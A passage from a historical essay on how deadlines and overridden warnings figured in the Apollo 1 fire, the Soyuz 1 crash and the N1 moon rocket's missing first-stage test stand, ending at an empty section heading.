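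Several people had argued against pure oxygen or warned about it. North American proposed in 1963 to study adding a second gas. *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, from a NASA history of the launch center, describes two warnings from 1964. Emmanuel Roth, a medical researcher, told NASA in a survey of possible cabin atmospheres that most fabrics would burn violently in pure oxygen, including some that manufacturers called flameproof. Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American, wrote in a journal article that the fire hazard was "especially great on the launching pad" and that nobody yet knew how to fight such a fire. Hendel identified the danger of a launch-pad fire more than two years before Apollo 1, though he was writing about spacecraft in general, with cabin oxygen at 5 psi.

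### Why the hatch opened inwards

To get out, the crew had to go through three hatches, and the innermost opened into the cabin. In space, cabin pressure held that hatch against its frame, which reduced leaks and kept it from flying open. But the same pressure could trap the crew on the pad, because each psi of extra cabin pressure put 144 pounds of force on every square foot of the hatch, and nobody could pull it open until the cabin had vented.

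The Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had hatches that opened quickly. For Apollo, North American once proposed a hatch with explosive charges, so that the crew could bail out by parachute before landing. NASA decided that an accidental opening in space was the greater risk, and Myers testified that the company had agreed. The astronauts also asked for a new hatch, mainly to make it easier to do spacewalks and leave the spacecraft, but NASA put off the change until a later version of Apollo.

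The deadline does not seem to explain either the oxygen or the hatch. Officials chose both by weighing one danger against another, but they assumed they had removed everything that could start a fire. According to the Senate committee, NASA left out a fire extinguishing system because of the same assumption. The crew therefore had little protection if the assumption was wrong.

### Spacecraft 012 arrives unfinished

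Spacecraft 012, assigned to flight 204, was on North American's production line when Phillips's team visited. NASA certified it as flightworthy in August 1966, and the command module reached Florida on 26 August with a list of unfinished work.

The Review Board found that nobody knew how many items were open when the command module left the factory. North American had not carried out 113 significant engineering orders, which are instructions to make or change something. Engineers released another 623 after delivery, and 22 of these were missing from the spacecraft's records at the time of the fire. Spacecraft 012 had also needed more work in Florida than the first crewed Gemini. The Board cautioned that Apollo was much more complex, but still inferred that North American might have shipped the spacecraft before properly completing its design and manufacture. Phillips had complained about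 the same practice eight months before the delivery.

The unit that controlled the cabin's air and temperature had to go back to the factory twice. Test teams worked around the clock and took only Christmas and New Year's Day off. According to *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, as many workers as could fit inside the command module were constantly replacing equipment and making changes. Teflon insulation is easy to damage, so workers risked damaging it each time they went in. After the fire, investigators found a wrench socket left in the spacecraft.

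Still, the team was not in a desperate rush in January. Managers had revised the schedule in November and December, and by 5 January the work was six days ahead of it. A backup crew had completed an altitude chamber test on 30 December and said it was satisfied with the spacecraft.

### 27 January by the clock

The test on 27 January was a "plugs-out" test, in which the spacecraft and rocket went through a simulated launch with their external cables disconnected. North American and NASA issued a 209-page revision of the test procedure at 5:30 the evening before, and four more pages at 10 a.m., two hours after the test had started. The Board concluded that the changes did not contribute to the fire but had left people too little time to learn the procedure.

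Grissom entered the spacecraft at 1 p.m. and soon noticed an odd smell in his oxygen supply. Investigators later found that the smell had nothing to do with the fire. At 2:45, technicians began filling the cabin with oxygen. Radio faults stopped the countdown at about 5:40, and at 6:20, with ten minutes left in the countdown, the team was still trying to fix them.

| Time (p.m.) | Seconds after the first report of fire | What happened |
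|---|---:|---|
| 6:30:54.8 | −10 | Instruments recorded a brief disturbance in the spacecraft's electrical power. |
| 6:31:04.7 | 0 | The crew reported a fire. |
| 6:31:12 | 7 | The fire spread beyond the area where it had started. |
| 6:31:16.8 | 12 | The crew's last transmission began. |
| 6:31:19.4 | 15 | The cabin ruptured at a pressure of at least 29 psi. |
| 6:31:30 | 25 | By about this time, the atmosphere in the cabin was lethal. |
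| 6:32:35 | 90 | This is the earliest the crew could have got out by the normal procedure. |
| 6:36 | 295 | By about this time, pad workers had opened all three hatches. |

The Board never identified the exact source of the fire. It thought that the most likely cause was an electrical arc near the floor on the left side, close to Grissom's couch, and that the power disturbance probably marked the moment of ignition. Even if the crew had started on the hatch at ignition, they would have had only about 25 seconds before the cabin burst, and opening the hatch took 90. Shortly before the rupture, the pressure was putting about 2,000 pounds of force on each square foot of the hatch.

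White seems to have followed the emergency procedure anyway. Witnesses watching the window on television saw what looked like him reaching for the hatch handle. Grissom was supposed to open a valve to vent the cabin, but flames were between him and it. The Board calculated that opening the valve would have delayed the rupture by less than a second.

Workers outside ran back into thick smoke to open the hatches. Any working masks they had were designed for toxic gas and were inadequate in dense smoke. The first firefighters arrived almost nine minutes after the alarm, and the first doctor almost twelve. According to the Board's medical analysis, the crew could not have been revived after about four minutes. A properly equipped standby team might have opened the hatches within that time, but there is no way to tell whether that would have saved anyone.

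### Warnings about fire and workmanship

After Roth and Hendel warned about oxygen in print, oxygen fires broke out between 1964 and 1966 at an Air Force base, a Navy diving unit and an aerospace company's plant in California. In a review of a book about test chambers, Ronald Newswald predicted that the first space casualty would occur on the ground, citing flight schedules as one reason. He was right that it would happen on the ground, but he did not identify a part or procedure that anyone could have fixed.

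Thomas Baron, a quality inspector for North American in Florida, complained about poor workmanship, dirt, faulty installation and unauthorized changes to test procedures. He believed his reports never got past his supervisor. In December 1966 he described the problems to a fellow hospital patient, who worked at the space center and alerted NASA's quality control office. A NASA inspector interviewed Baron twice and briefed Kurt Debus, the director of the center, and Rocco Petrone, a senior manager there. Petrone asked North American to look into Baron's complaints.

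The company interviewed Baron and then dismissed him in early January. On 24 January he gave the NASA inspector a 57-page report, and Petrone received a copy two days later, the day before the fire. His objections were therefore blocked only briefly, and reached the top of the space center within days of his conversation in the hospital.

The quality of Baron's warning is harder to judge. According to a local reporter, North American's head of quality control in Florida agreed that most of the faults Baron listed were real. *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* concludes that none was serious enough to cause a disaster, and that much of his evidence was hearsay. That judgment, from NASA's own history, is perhaps a little generous to NASA, because Baron had named the cabling and life support systems, and the Board later found serious deficiencies in the wiring and the environmental control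 system. But nothing in that account suggests that he warned about pure oxygen or asked anyone to stop the test, so NASA could have fixed every fault he listed and still filled a cabin containing a lot of nylon with oxygen.

A warning from Hilliard Paige, an executive at General Electric, could matter more. Some months before the accident, Paige is said to have written to Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft program, about the danger of fire. If Shea received a specific warning and decided to carry on, he overrode a safety objection, even if he had good reasons. The inquiries do not establish what he was told. The Senate committee's report on the fire does not mention the letter. Senators did discuss a General Electric report at the May 1967 hearing, but that was a list of known faults, mainly in another spacecraft, and it was dated two months after the fire.

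### A test that nobody classed as hazardous

North American had to identify hazardous tests using NASA's criteria. It planned 104 tests of Spacecraft 012 and classed 54 as hazardous. The criteria covered fueled rockets, self-igniting or very cold propellants, high-pressure tanks, live explosives and altitude chambers, but not a cabin full of oxygen on the pad. Because the plugs-out test met none of these criteria, no fire, rescue or medical team stood by.

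The astronauts also trusted the classification and thought the plugs-out test was safe. In September 1966 they had asked to practice an emergency escape at the end of it, because the next full rehearsal would involve a fueled rocket and therefore count as hazardous.

Experience seemed to support them, though the evidence from Spacecraft 012 was weak. The Mercury and Gemini programs had used pure oxygen successfully, and Spacecraft 012 had already spent six and a quarter hours filled with oxygen above normal air pressure, about two and a half times as long as on 27 January. If a spacecraft in that condition caught fire at random, on average once every ten hours, it would still have had about a 54 percent chance of getting through those earlier tests without a fire.

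Afterwards, the people in charge admitted they had missed the danger. Myers told the senators that the criteria should have covered tests in pure oxygen. Debus said he found it very difficult to understand "why we did not think deeply enough" to see that the test was very hazardous. He said his staff had considered a fire possible but had no idea how fast it would spread. Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on the Review Board, said none of the astronauts had seriously considered a fire in the spacecraft.

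These men had reason to say they had made an honest mistake rather than knowingly taken a risk. But the astronauts asked for escape practice before the fire, which supports that account. The absence of a rescue team also supports it, since keeping one on the pad would have taken little time.

### What the inquiries said about the schedule

Critics blamed the deadline almost at once. Senator William Fulbright attributed the fire to an "inflexible, but meaningless" goal, and the *New York Times* took a similar view, but President Johnson kept the goal.

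The Review Board's account of the accident and its list of findings do not mention the end-of-decade deadline. The Board described unfinished orders, late procedures and an unsigned checklist, but did not ask whether people had been short of time. Its broadest explanation was that the Apollo team had concentrated on the difficult problems of space travel and neglected "mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety." Six of its eight members worked for NASA, including the director of spacecraft operations at the Kennedy Space Center. They knew the spacecraft well and criticized NASA's technical work harshly, but they were badly placed to question a president's deadline.

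The Senate committee blamed the accident on overconfidence after years of success with pure oxygen. It defended the target date as essential for managing the program, which it said would otherwise take more and more time and money, but it insisted that safety come first "even at the expense of target dates." Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy went further in an additional statement. They did not want NASA to treat 1969 as fixed and wrote that delaying the landing into the 1970s for safety would be no disaster.

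The committee did not explain how a manager at NASA or North American would know when the deadline had to be postponed. It also made little use of Webb's November 1967 testimony, which it printed in a footnote. Webb said that the redesigned spacecraft included some improvements that NASA had known about at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule." He gave the removal of combustible material as an example, though he may have been illustrating what NASA learned after the fire, which he mentioned in the same sentence.

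### An override or an unrecognized hazard?

The managers who approved the test had not recognized the danger of fire. They had classed the test as safe using criteria that left out that danger. The crew agreed with them, and the managers knew of no objection.

The earlier design decisions are less clear. NASA had commissioned Roth's survey, so his warning had certainly reached the agency. But these accounts do not show that Mueller, Shea or the people who wrote the safety criteria weighed and rejected it. The knowledge seems to have stayed with specialists in cabin atmospheres, while the people planning tests relied on past success. Proof of Paige's warning would greatly strengthen the case that Shea, at least, overrode safety concerns.

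Setting fire to a full-scale model of the cabin would have revealed the danger. The Board had this done within ten weeks of the accident, and the model burned much as the spacecraft had. NASA could have fitted such a test into the program years earlier, but nobody had seen a need for it, so more time alone would not have revealed the danger. The Board also criticized the lack of a vibration test on a complete spacecraft, which might have exposed badly secured wiring. North American objected that this test would cost too much for what it would reveal.

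The schedule may still have made the fire more likely and more severe. North American shipped an unfinished spacecraft, and many workers then modified it around fragile wiring. If one of them damaged the insulation that failed, the rush helped start the fire, but the flames destroyed the evidence. Webb's testimony bears on how fast the fire spread. If NASA knew before January 1967 that it could remove most of the combustible material, and left it in to protect the launch dates, the deadline contributed to the crew's deaths even though nobody overrode a warning about the test.

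The astronauts already had a veto, so creating one would not have prevented the fire. According to Borman, they had the right to stay out of any spacecraft they thought unsafe. The test team could also stop, and that afternoon it held the countdown for more than an hour to investigate the smell in Grissom's oxygen. It continued the test after discussing the smell with him.

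## 1967 to 1969: Soyuz 1 and Apollo's recovery

On 24 April 1967, three months after the Apollo fire, the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when his spacecraft, Soyuz 1, hit the ground at about 144 kilometers an hour. Every earlier uncrewed Soyuz flight had run into serious trouble, so the people who approved his launch had far clearer warnings than the managers of Apollo 1. NASA began rebuilding its own spacecraft that spring and landed a crew on the Moon in July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline.

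### Three failed tests

No Soviet crew had flown since March 1965, while NASA had flown ten Gemini missions and learned to dock spacecraft in orbit. Soviet managers counted on Soyuz to catch up. A stripped-down Soyuz was also supposed to carry cosmonauts around the Moon, and Siddiqi reports that a February 1967 decree set the first such flight for June or July.

The spacecraft was in poor shape. Engineers began testing the first flight model on the ground in May 1966. They expected to take thirty days but took four months and found 2,123 defects. Two of seven parachute drops from an aircraft failed. The hatch was so narrow that a cosmonaut in a spacesuit could barely get through it. Vasily Mishin, who ran Korolev's bureau after Korolev died in January 1966, refused to enlarge it on the first vehicles because that would have taken months, so the cosmonauts would wear their backpacks at the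 waist instead.

Then came three attempts to fly Soyuz without a crew:

- On 28 November 1966, the first Soyuz lost most of the propellant for one set of thrusters within fifteen minutes of reaching orbit. Controllers got it down two days later with short bursts of the main engine, but it overshot towards China and its self-destruct charge blew it up.
- On 14 December, the rocket's engines shut down on the pad. Workers had already returned when the escape system fired, 27 minutes later, because its gyroscopes were still running and had sensed the rocket tilt. The fire destroyed the rocket and the pad and killed a major named Korostylev.
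- On 7 February 1967, the third Soyuz failed to turn its solar panels towards the Sun, came down on the ice of the Aral Sea and sank. Engineers found a hole 30 millimeters long in its base, where a plug in the heat shield had been a bad fit. The loss of air would have killed a crew, since cosmonauts were not going to wear spacesuits during the descent.

### The decision to fly Komarov

In February and March, two of Mishin's deputies considered whether to fly another uncrewed test or go straight to a crewed flight. Most of the designers and engineers they consulted favored a crewed flight. They had some reason to, since many of the faults were in automatic systems that a cosmonaut could have operated by hand, and several members of the State Commission, including its chairman, Kerim Kerimov, believed that a pilot could have saved the first Soyuz.

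No pilot could have repaired the hole in the third spacecraft's heat shield. Mishin's engineers responded by making the shield in one piece and reinforcing the parts they distrusted. But nobody had flown the new shield, and Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief in the bureau, objected that it needed more testing.

Siddiqi's later article in The Space Review, *Fifty years later*, names two more objectors: Aleksandr Mrykin, a general at the industry's leading research institute, and Anatoly Kirillov, a deputy chief of the launch site. All three were outvoted, at different meetings. Prudnikov had named a part and given a reason, so going ahead meant overriding him, but most of the people who did so were also specialists.

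The plan was for Komarov to launch alone in Soyuz 1 and for three cosmonauts to follow a day later in Soyuz 2. After the ships docked, two of the three would climb across to Komarov's ship in spacesuits and return to Earth with him. On 14 April technical managers reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft to the State Commission, which decided to begin fueling anyway.

The next day Nikolai Kamanin, the Air Force general in charge of cosmonaut training, wrote in his journal that he was not fully confident of success but saw "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object to the launch." By then, the burden of proof had shifted to the objectors. Kamanin had told an official meeting in March that Mishin vouched for the heat shield and that "we believe Mishin." Earlier that month, he had told Warsaw Radio that the Apollo astronauts died because of haste and that the Soviet program was not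 rushing.

### What is known about the pressure

There is good evidence that officials hurried the work. The design bureau's official history, which Siddiqi quotes, mentions government pressure. It describes a deputy minister holding a meeting in the assembly shop every morning and signing a list of bonuses for speeding up the job. Siddiqi concludes that Brezhnev, by then the Party leader, and Ustinov, the Party secretary who oversaw the space program, wanted the flight soon. He also thinks, more tentatively, that the flight's managers timed it roughly for the May Day holiday.

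It is harder to show that anyone in the Kremlin forced the launch on unwilling engineers. An engineer who emigrated in the 1970s wrote that the Party had ordered the launch, and he repeated a rumor that Mishin had objected. Siddiqi doubts that Mishin objected, since Mishin himself recommended the flight. When Mishin telephoned Brezhnev and Ustinov after the meeting of 14 April, Ustinov sounded anxious about the flight. In 1990 Mishin complained that ignorant officials had always rushed him, but he denied that this had led his deputies to approve a ship they did not trust. His denial is weak evidence because he had his own decision to defend, but it fits the record of the meetings.

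A more dramatic version has circulated since 2011. As IFLScience recounts it, Yuri Gagarin and senior technicians found 203 structural problems in the spacecraft and listed them in a ten-page memo, which nobody dared to take to Brezhnev. The story comes from *Starman*, a biography of Gagarin that relies on Venyamin Russayev, a former KGB officer. IFLScience says Russayev was interviewed for the book, but according to Gizmodo, the journalist who first publicized the story later learned that the biographers may never have met him. Live Science's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* reports that historians reject most of the story.

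The memo matters more than the figure of 203. If the story were true, frightened subordinates blocked an objection to Soyuz 1 and kept the truth from the top leader. The documented 101 anomalies suggest otherwise, because managers read them out to the body that had to approve the launch, and it still gave its approval.

Secrecy helped other legends to spread. Air & Space Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* mentions a story, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, that Komarov screamed over the radio as he fell. In another story, he spoke to a weeping Prime Minister Kosygin. Siddiqi denied this in a reply quoted by RFE/RL. The recordings of Komarov's conversations with the ground contain neither event, and he sounds calm nearly throughout.

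### A day in orbit

Soyuz 1 reached orbit early on 23 April, and Komarov reported almost at once that he could not see the left solar panel. It had caught on the spacecraft's outer covering. The other panel gave him about half the current he needed, and only when he could keep it pointed at the Sun.

He also had trouble telling which way the ship was facing, which he had to know before firing the main engine to come home. The sensor that tracked the Sun and stars had fogged up. A second system sensed charged particles around the ship, but exhaust from the thrusters disturbed it. Controllers canceled Soyuz 2 and told him to prepare to land.

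According to the transcripts in The Space Review, the first attempt to leave orbit failed when the particle sensors lost their signal in the Earth's shadow and the control system correctly kept the engine from firing. A manual attempt soon afterwards also failed. With the batteries running down, Komarov lined the ship up by eye against the horizon, used the gyroscopes to hold it steady through the dark side of the orbit, checked it again in daylight and fired the engine for 146 seconds. He had never trained for this maneuver. In this case a pilot did make up for faulty automatic systems, as some engineers had argued he could.

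The official inquiry reconstructed what happened next:

1. A small braking parachute opened and slowed the capsule. It should then have pulled out the main parachute.
2. The main parachute was packed tightly in a cylindrical container. When the container's lid came off in thin air, the much higher pressure in the cabin squeezed its walls inwards and jammed the parachute.
3. A sensor detected that the capsule was falling too fast and released the reserve parachute.
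4. The braking parachute was still attached above the capsule. The reserve tangled with it and never filled with air.

Engineers also passed around an unofficial explanation, which Chertok later published. Workers baked the capsules in an oven to harden the resin in their heat protection. In RussianSpaceWeb's account of Chertok's theory, the earlier, uncrewed capsules were baked without their parachute containers, which were late. The Soyuz 1 capsule was baked with its container in place but without the container's cover, which was not ready, so resin could have got inside and left the walls rough and sticky. Some factory workers angrily denied this. If the theory is true, late parts contributed directly to Komarov's death.

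### Would another test have saved him?

The three earlier vehicles could hardly have revealed the fault. One blew up before its parachute was due to open, and one never left the pad. The third had a hole in its base, which equalized the pressure that would otherwise have squeezed the container. At least four drop tests had also failed to reveal the problem, which the investigators attributed to chance. That is plausible, since a parachute that jams one time in three would still open in all four drops about 20 percent of the time.

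But Siddiqi points out that under either explanation Soyuz 2 would probably have crashed too, killing three more people. By the same reasoning, an uncrewed capsule built the same way and flown with its base intact would very likely have hit the ground at full speed.

The case against haste is stronger for Soyuz 1 than for the R-16 or Apollo 1, where nobody had proposed the test that would have found the fault. Before Soyuz 1, Mishin's team had discussed another uncrewed flight and decided against it. None of the three objectors foresaw a parachute failure, and Prudnikov was worried about the heat shield. His advice would probably still have saved Komarov, because a complete test flight tries out every part of the spacecraft, including parts nobody suspects.

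Another uncrewed test would have taken perhaps two months, judging by the eight weeks between the pad explosion and the flight of the third Soyuz. The next Soviet crew did not fly until 26 October 1968, eighteen months after the accident, and six uncrewed Soyuz spacecraft flew in between. Skipping the test did not cause all of that delay, because an uncrewed crash would also have forced the engineers to redesign the parachute container. After the accident, they made it conical, enlarged it and polished the inside. The chief designer of the parachutes lost his job, although his organization would not have been at fault if the resin theory was correct.

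### Rebuilding Apollo

NASA launched its next crew on 11 October 1968, more than twenty months after the fire and fifteen days before the next Soviet crew. By then it had changed the spacecraft a great deal, having stopped using the early version for crewed flights and moved to Block II, the version designed for the Moon, which already included many of the improvements the Review Board wanted.

Engineers replaced the old hatch arrangement, which took at least 90 seconds to open, with a single hatch that opened outwards within seconds. They covered and rerouted vulnerable wiring and replaced much of the nylon with coated glass-fiber fabric. They also added an emergency oxygen supply and a fire extinguisher that used jellied water. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences considered the strict new limits on combustible material more important than any other change.

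NASA took longer to decide what atmosphere the cabin should have on the launch pad. By January 1968 it had modified the spacecraft to use either air or pure oxygen and was waiting for fire tests on a full-scale cabin. After those tests it chose a mixture of 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen. This gave the cabin roughly three times as much oxygen as ordinary air, compared with more than five times as much on the night of the fire. The crew breathed pure oxygen in their suits, and after launch the cabin switched to oxygen at the lower pressure used in space.

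NASA also began classing every test in pure oxygen as hazardous, put rescue equipment on the pad and trained the support crews to use it. It set up a flight safety office that did not report to the managers responsible for the schedule, and Congress ordered NASA to appoint an outside safety panel. The astronauts took part in all the planning, and NASA promised not to fly a crew until the astronauts were completely satisfied.

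### Why the 1969 date survived

NASA let the nearer dates slip. In May 1967 Mueller expected the first crewed flight in about March 1968. Phillips later told Congress it would be May 1968 at the earliest, and by the end of 1967 NASA was aiming for the following summer or autumn. The redesign repeatedly took more work than estimated. The Senate committee found no fault with the delay.

These delays pushed back the landing by less than their full length, because the Saturn V and the lunar lander were also late, and engineers kept working on both while the command module was grounded. NASA also dropped a plan to practice in Earth orbit with pairs of smaller rockets and moved that work to the Saturn V.

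Money was not much of an obstacle either. In May 1967, NASA's estimate for the whole program rose by $472 million, or about 2 percent, from $22.718 billion to $23.190 billion, mostly because of the longer schedule. Mueller still expected a delay of about a year then, so the true cost was probably higher.

In early 1968 NASA told senators that it could still land by the end of 1969 if it succeeded within the first nine flights of the Saturn V, and it landed on the sixth. The same deadline was in force when North American shipped Spacecraft 012 unfinished and during the twenty months NASA took to repair the design, so it cannot by itself explain why the two periods went so differently. The fire had made the danger impossible to overlook and gave managers a reason for delay that Congress would accept.

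### All-up testing

NASA had time for that pause partly because of a decision Mueller had made in the autumn of 1963. Two NASA engineers had told him that the chance of landing on the Moon within the decade was about one in ten. Wernher von Braun's rocket team planned to test the Saturn V one stage at a time, launching the first stage with dummy upper stages and adding working ones on later flights. Mueller ordered the team to fly the complete rocket, with a spacecraft, on the first launch, an approach that became known as "all-up" testing.

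Mueller argued that engineers learn very little from a dummy stage. If the first stage works, they have wasted a chance to test the rest of the rocket. If it fails with real upper stages on top, they lose expensive hardware, but they would have had to fix the first stage anyway. The obvious weakness was that several new stages might fail together, making the results hard to interpret. Von Braun's engineers were used to changing one thing at a time, and many of them thought testing all the stages at once was reckless.

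A deadline had therefore led NASA to take the seemingly dangerous shortcut of dropping flight tests, but Mueller kept the ground tests. Engineers ran the engines separately, then fired every complete Saturn V stage on a test stand before it flew. This work exposed serious weaknesses. In May 1966 a second stage burst during a pressure test in Mississippi, destroying the stage but not a whole rocket. The Soviets first launched their N1 moon rocket without ever firing its complete first stage on the ground.

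The first Saturn V lifted off on 9 November 1967 on the uncrewed Apollo 4 flight, which Seamans describes as a test of whether the rocket could meet its complex requirements. All three stages worked, the third stage restarted in orbit, and the spacecraft's heat shield survived reentry at nearly the speed of a return from the Moon.

### From Apollo 6 to the Moon

The second Saturn V, which launched the uncrewed Apollo 6 in April 1968, did much worse. The first stage shook lengthwise, and part of the structure below the spacecraft broke away. Two of the second stage's five engines shut down early. The third stage reached orbit but failed to restart, so a lunar mission could not have continued to the Moon.

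Engineers traced one engine failure and the failed restart to broken flexible fuel lines. The same lines had survived on the ground because frost formed on them in the air and damped their vibration, but they broke in a vacuum chamber. Ground firings had made all-up testing much safer, but they could not reproduce a vacuum. The other engine shut down because of a wiring error, which sent the command to close the first engine's valve to the second engine instead. To reduce the shaking, the engineers used pockets of helium in the oxygen lines as shock absorbers and tested the repair in a ground firing.

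NASA then faced much the same choice as Mishin had a year earlier. At the start of 1968 it planned a third uncrewed Saturn V flight, but it decided to put a crew on the third rocket instead. Like the Soviet engineers, it trusted repairs that had never flown, so its caution after the fire clearly had limits.

NASA did have better evidence. One Saturn V had already flown almost perfectly, whereas no Soyuz had. Engineers had also reproduced the rocket's main faults and checked the repairs on the ground. The Saturn V also had a system to pull the crew away if the rocket failed during launch.

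In August 1968 George Low, who had taken over the Apollo spacecraft program after the fire, proposed sending a crew to orbit the Moon without a lunar lander. The lander they were supposed to test in Earth orbit would not be ready until early 1969. Flying only the command and service modules would let NASA practice navigation and communication at lunar distance without waiting for it. The race with the Soviet Union made the change more attractive. American intelligence expected the Soviets to send cosmonauts around the Moon soon, and an uncrewed Soviet craft made the trip in September.

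NASA made the plan depend on Apollo 7, the first crewed flight of the rebuilt spacecraft. Its crew spent almost eleven days in Earth orbit in October and fired the main engine eight times. NASA did not commit Apollo 8 to the Moon until November. Frank Borman, James Lovell and William Anders left on 21 December, circled the Moon ten times and came home safely.

Apollo 8 saved time and taught NASA a great deal, but its crew depended on a single main engine to leave lunar orbit and had no lander as a backup. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon in April 1970, the crew survived by using their lander's engine, air and power. Without a lander, the Apollo 8 crew would not have survived the same explosion.

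## 1962 to 1974: the N1 moon rocket

Between February 1969 and November 1972, the Soviet Union launched its moon rocket, the N1, four times without a crew. Each rocket failed before its first stage had finished firing. Engineers had never fired a complete first stage on the ground. One of Korolev's deputies had fought hard for a test stand to do this, but Korolev turned him down, so the N1 does not fit well with the usual account of politicians overruling engineers.

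### How the N1 became a moon rocket

*Rockets and People* (Chertok, 2011) traces the N1 to a government decree of June 1960, which called for a launcher that could put 40 to 50 tons into orbit by 1963 and a larger one for 60 to 80 tons by 1967. Chertok, one of Korolev's deputies, says the chief designers picked 80 tons themselves because it was the most they dared to promise. He calls this their first design error in the Moon race, because they should have worked out what a crew would need to land on the Moon and return, and then sized the rocket to match.

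In May 1961, twelve days before Kennedy's speech to Congress, the Soviet government ordered the N1, with a target date of 1965. It cut the project back to a paper study in April 1962, then revived it that September with flight tests again planned for 1965. At this stage the rocket's main official purpose was military. One proposed use was to launch several hundred satellites that would detect and destroy enemy missiles.

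The Soviet government did not make a moon landing the N1's main purpose until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* links the decision to an American launch that May, which put a model of the Apollo spacecraft into orbit and made NASA's schedule hard to dismiss. When Korolev and Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, asked Khrushchev whether they were going to the Moon, he told them not to let the Americans have it. The August decree set the first test flights for 1966 and the landing for 1967 or 1968.

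By then the rocket's basic design was two years old, and it was too weak for a moon landing with a single launch. Korolev's team had planned to launch three N1s for each expedition and assemble the spacecraft in orbit. Korolev dropped this plan because his rivals would have attacked it as complicated, unreliable and expensive. A single N1 therefore had to lift about 95 tons instead of 75. The designers added six engines to the 24 on the first stage and decided to land only one cosmonaut. The weight limit was so tight that some engineers proposed pumping the air out of the rocket's hollow tubes to save a few kilograms.

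### Who wanted the impossible dates

The designers helped the politicians set these deadlines. According to Chertok, the heads of the design bureaus proposed unrealistic dates for their own organizations. The ministers who signed them remembered that under Stalin a man could lose his life for missing a deadline.

Vladimir Barmin, who was building the launch site, mocked the 1962 plan to Korolev's face. The plan gave Barmin until 31 December 1965 to hand over the launch pad, but Korolev was supposed to launch the rocket that same year. Barmin said this left "zero point zero seconds" to prepare the rocket.

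Korolev refused to ask for more time. In 1963 Valery Kalmykov, the minister in charge of radio electronics, asked Chertok privately whether he really expected a landing by November 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution. Chertok admitted he wasn't certain, but said a later date might let the project drag on forever. Kalmykov thought the designers needed six or seven years and wrote to the Central Committee proposing a postponement. Korolev was furious and sent a letter of protest.

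In June 1964 the government postponed the N1's first flight by one year, although everyone involved knew that a delay of at least three years was needed. Mikhail Ryazansky, who designed radio systems, compared this to cutting off a puppy's tail a little at a time so that it would hurt less.

Korolev thus used the deadline to protect his project, much as Webb used the end-of-decade date to protect NASA's budget. But Congress funded Apollo, while the Soviet government never gave the N1 nearly enough money to meet its deadlines.

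### Korolev, Glushko and the 30 engines

Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, was the obvious choice to design the N1's. He and Korolev had worked together since the 1930s, and Korolev called him "my dearest friend" in a 1953 telegram, but by 1960 they were quarreling about propellants.

Korolev wanted to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen in the first stage. He eventually wanted to use liquid hydrogen in the upper stages, because it would let the rocket lift much more. Glushko was already building missile engines that used storable, poisonous propellants similar to those in the R-16. He offered Korolev an engine of this type with up to 600 tons of thrust, and said a kerosene engine that size would take far too long to develop.

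Lev Grishin, a deputy minister, brought the two men together in his office in the summer of 1960. They insulted each other so harshly that Grishin, Chertok and Mishin retreated to the corridor, where Grishin worried that a fistfight would break out. Grishin died a few months later of injuries from the R-16 explosion.

Pride made the quarrel between Korolev and Glushko worse, but both men had technical arguments. The storable propellants Glushko favored suited missiles that had to stand ready for months, and the military was about to order many such missiles. Korolev was right that hydrogen was practical, as American engineers soon showed. Chertok, who later worked for Glushko, thinks Glushko made a big mistake by refusing to build large kerosene and hydrogen engines in the early 1960s.

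Korolev turned instead to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed aircraft engines and was new to large rockets. Kuznetsov chose an advanced design in which the gas that drives the pumps then burns in the main chamber instead of being discarded. Smithsonian magazine calls this process highly risky for its time and says it kept the thrust of each engine relatively low. Kuznetsov's engine produced about 150 tons of thrust, compared with about 690 for each of the five engines on the Saturn V's first stage. The N1 therefore needed 30 of them. Eight of Glushko's engines would have been enough, although he hadn't built one that size either.

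After his defeat, Glushko joined Vladimir Chelomey, a missile designer who had employed Khrushchev's son, to promote a rival moon rocket called the UR-700. Lindroos's *The Soviet Manned Lunar Program* describes a third proposal, from Yangel, the designer of the R-16. In 1967, with work on the N1 well under way, Glushko and Chelomey got the Politburo to approve work on the UR-700 as well, though the government dropped it soon afterwards. Another project, with a different rocket and spacecraft, aimed only to fly two cosmonauts around the Moon. NASA's contractors also competed fiercely, but a company that lost an Apollo contract could not usually keep building its own version at government expense.

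### The missing test stand

The N1's first stage was too big to transport by rail, ship or air, so workers had to weld and assemble it at Baikonur. Engineers could fire the upper stages at an existing test center near Zagorsk, in the Moscow region. To fire the first stage, they would have had to build a stand at Baikonur or convert one of the N1's two launch pads.

Before the September 1962 decree, someone removed the test stand from the draft with Korolev's consent. Leonid Voskresensky, Korolev's deputy for testing, demanded that it be restored. He wanted to fire every stage with all its engines, in conditions as close to flight as possible. Gleb Tabakov, who ran the Zagorsk center and had spent more than ten years dealing with fires and explosions on test stands, agreed with him.

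Voskresensky, who had recently had a heart attack, told Chertok and another deputy on an evening walk that he would still go fishing with them but would have nothing to do with the N1 if Korolev refused the stand. According to Smithsonian magazine, his argument with Korolev became a screaming match in which Korolev threatened to beat him with a stick. Korolev later apologized, but Voskresensky resigned in 1964.

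That December, Korolev told Chertok that the stand would cost a hundred million rubles and take three or four years, by Voskresensky's own rough estimate, so no testing could start before 1968. He said he understood the stand's benefits perfectly well, but "we can't pose that question now" if they wanted to build the N1 at all. He hoped that firing the engines one at a time would be enough.

Korolev overrode a specific objection from the deputy who knew the most about testing. He did so because the N1 had powerful enemies, and another large bill might have given them an excuse to cancel it. Officials had already warned the designers not to frighten the Politburo with the true cost, and the designers had submitted figures that were too low.

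Money seems to have mattered more than time. A stand ready in 1968 would have been two years late for the first flight in 1966 that the decree required. But the N1 did not fly until February 1969, so engineers could probably have used the stand before the first launch. The unrealistic date made the delay from testing look longer than it would have been. Building the stand could still have caused some delay, because it would have competed for builders with the launch site, which was also behind schedule.

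### A warning in Ustinov's office

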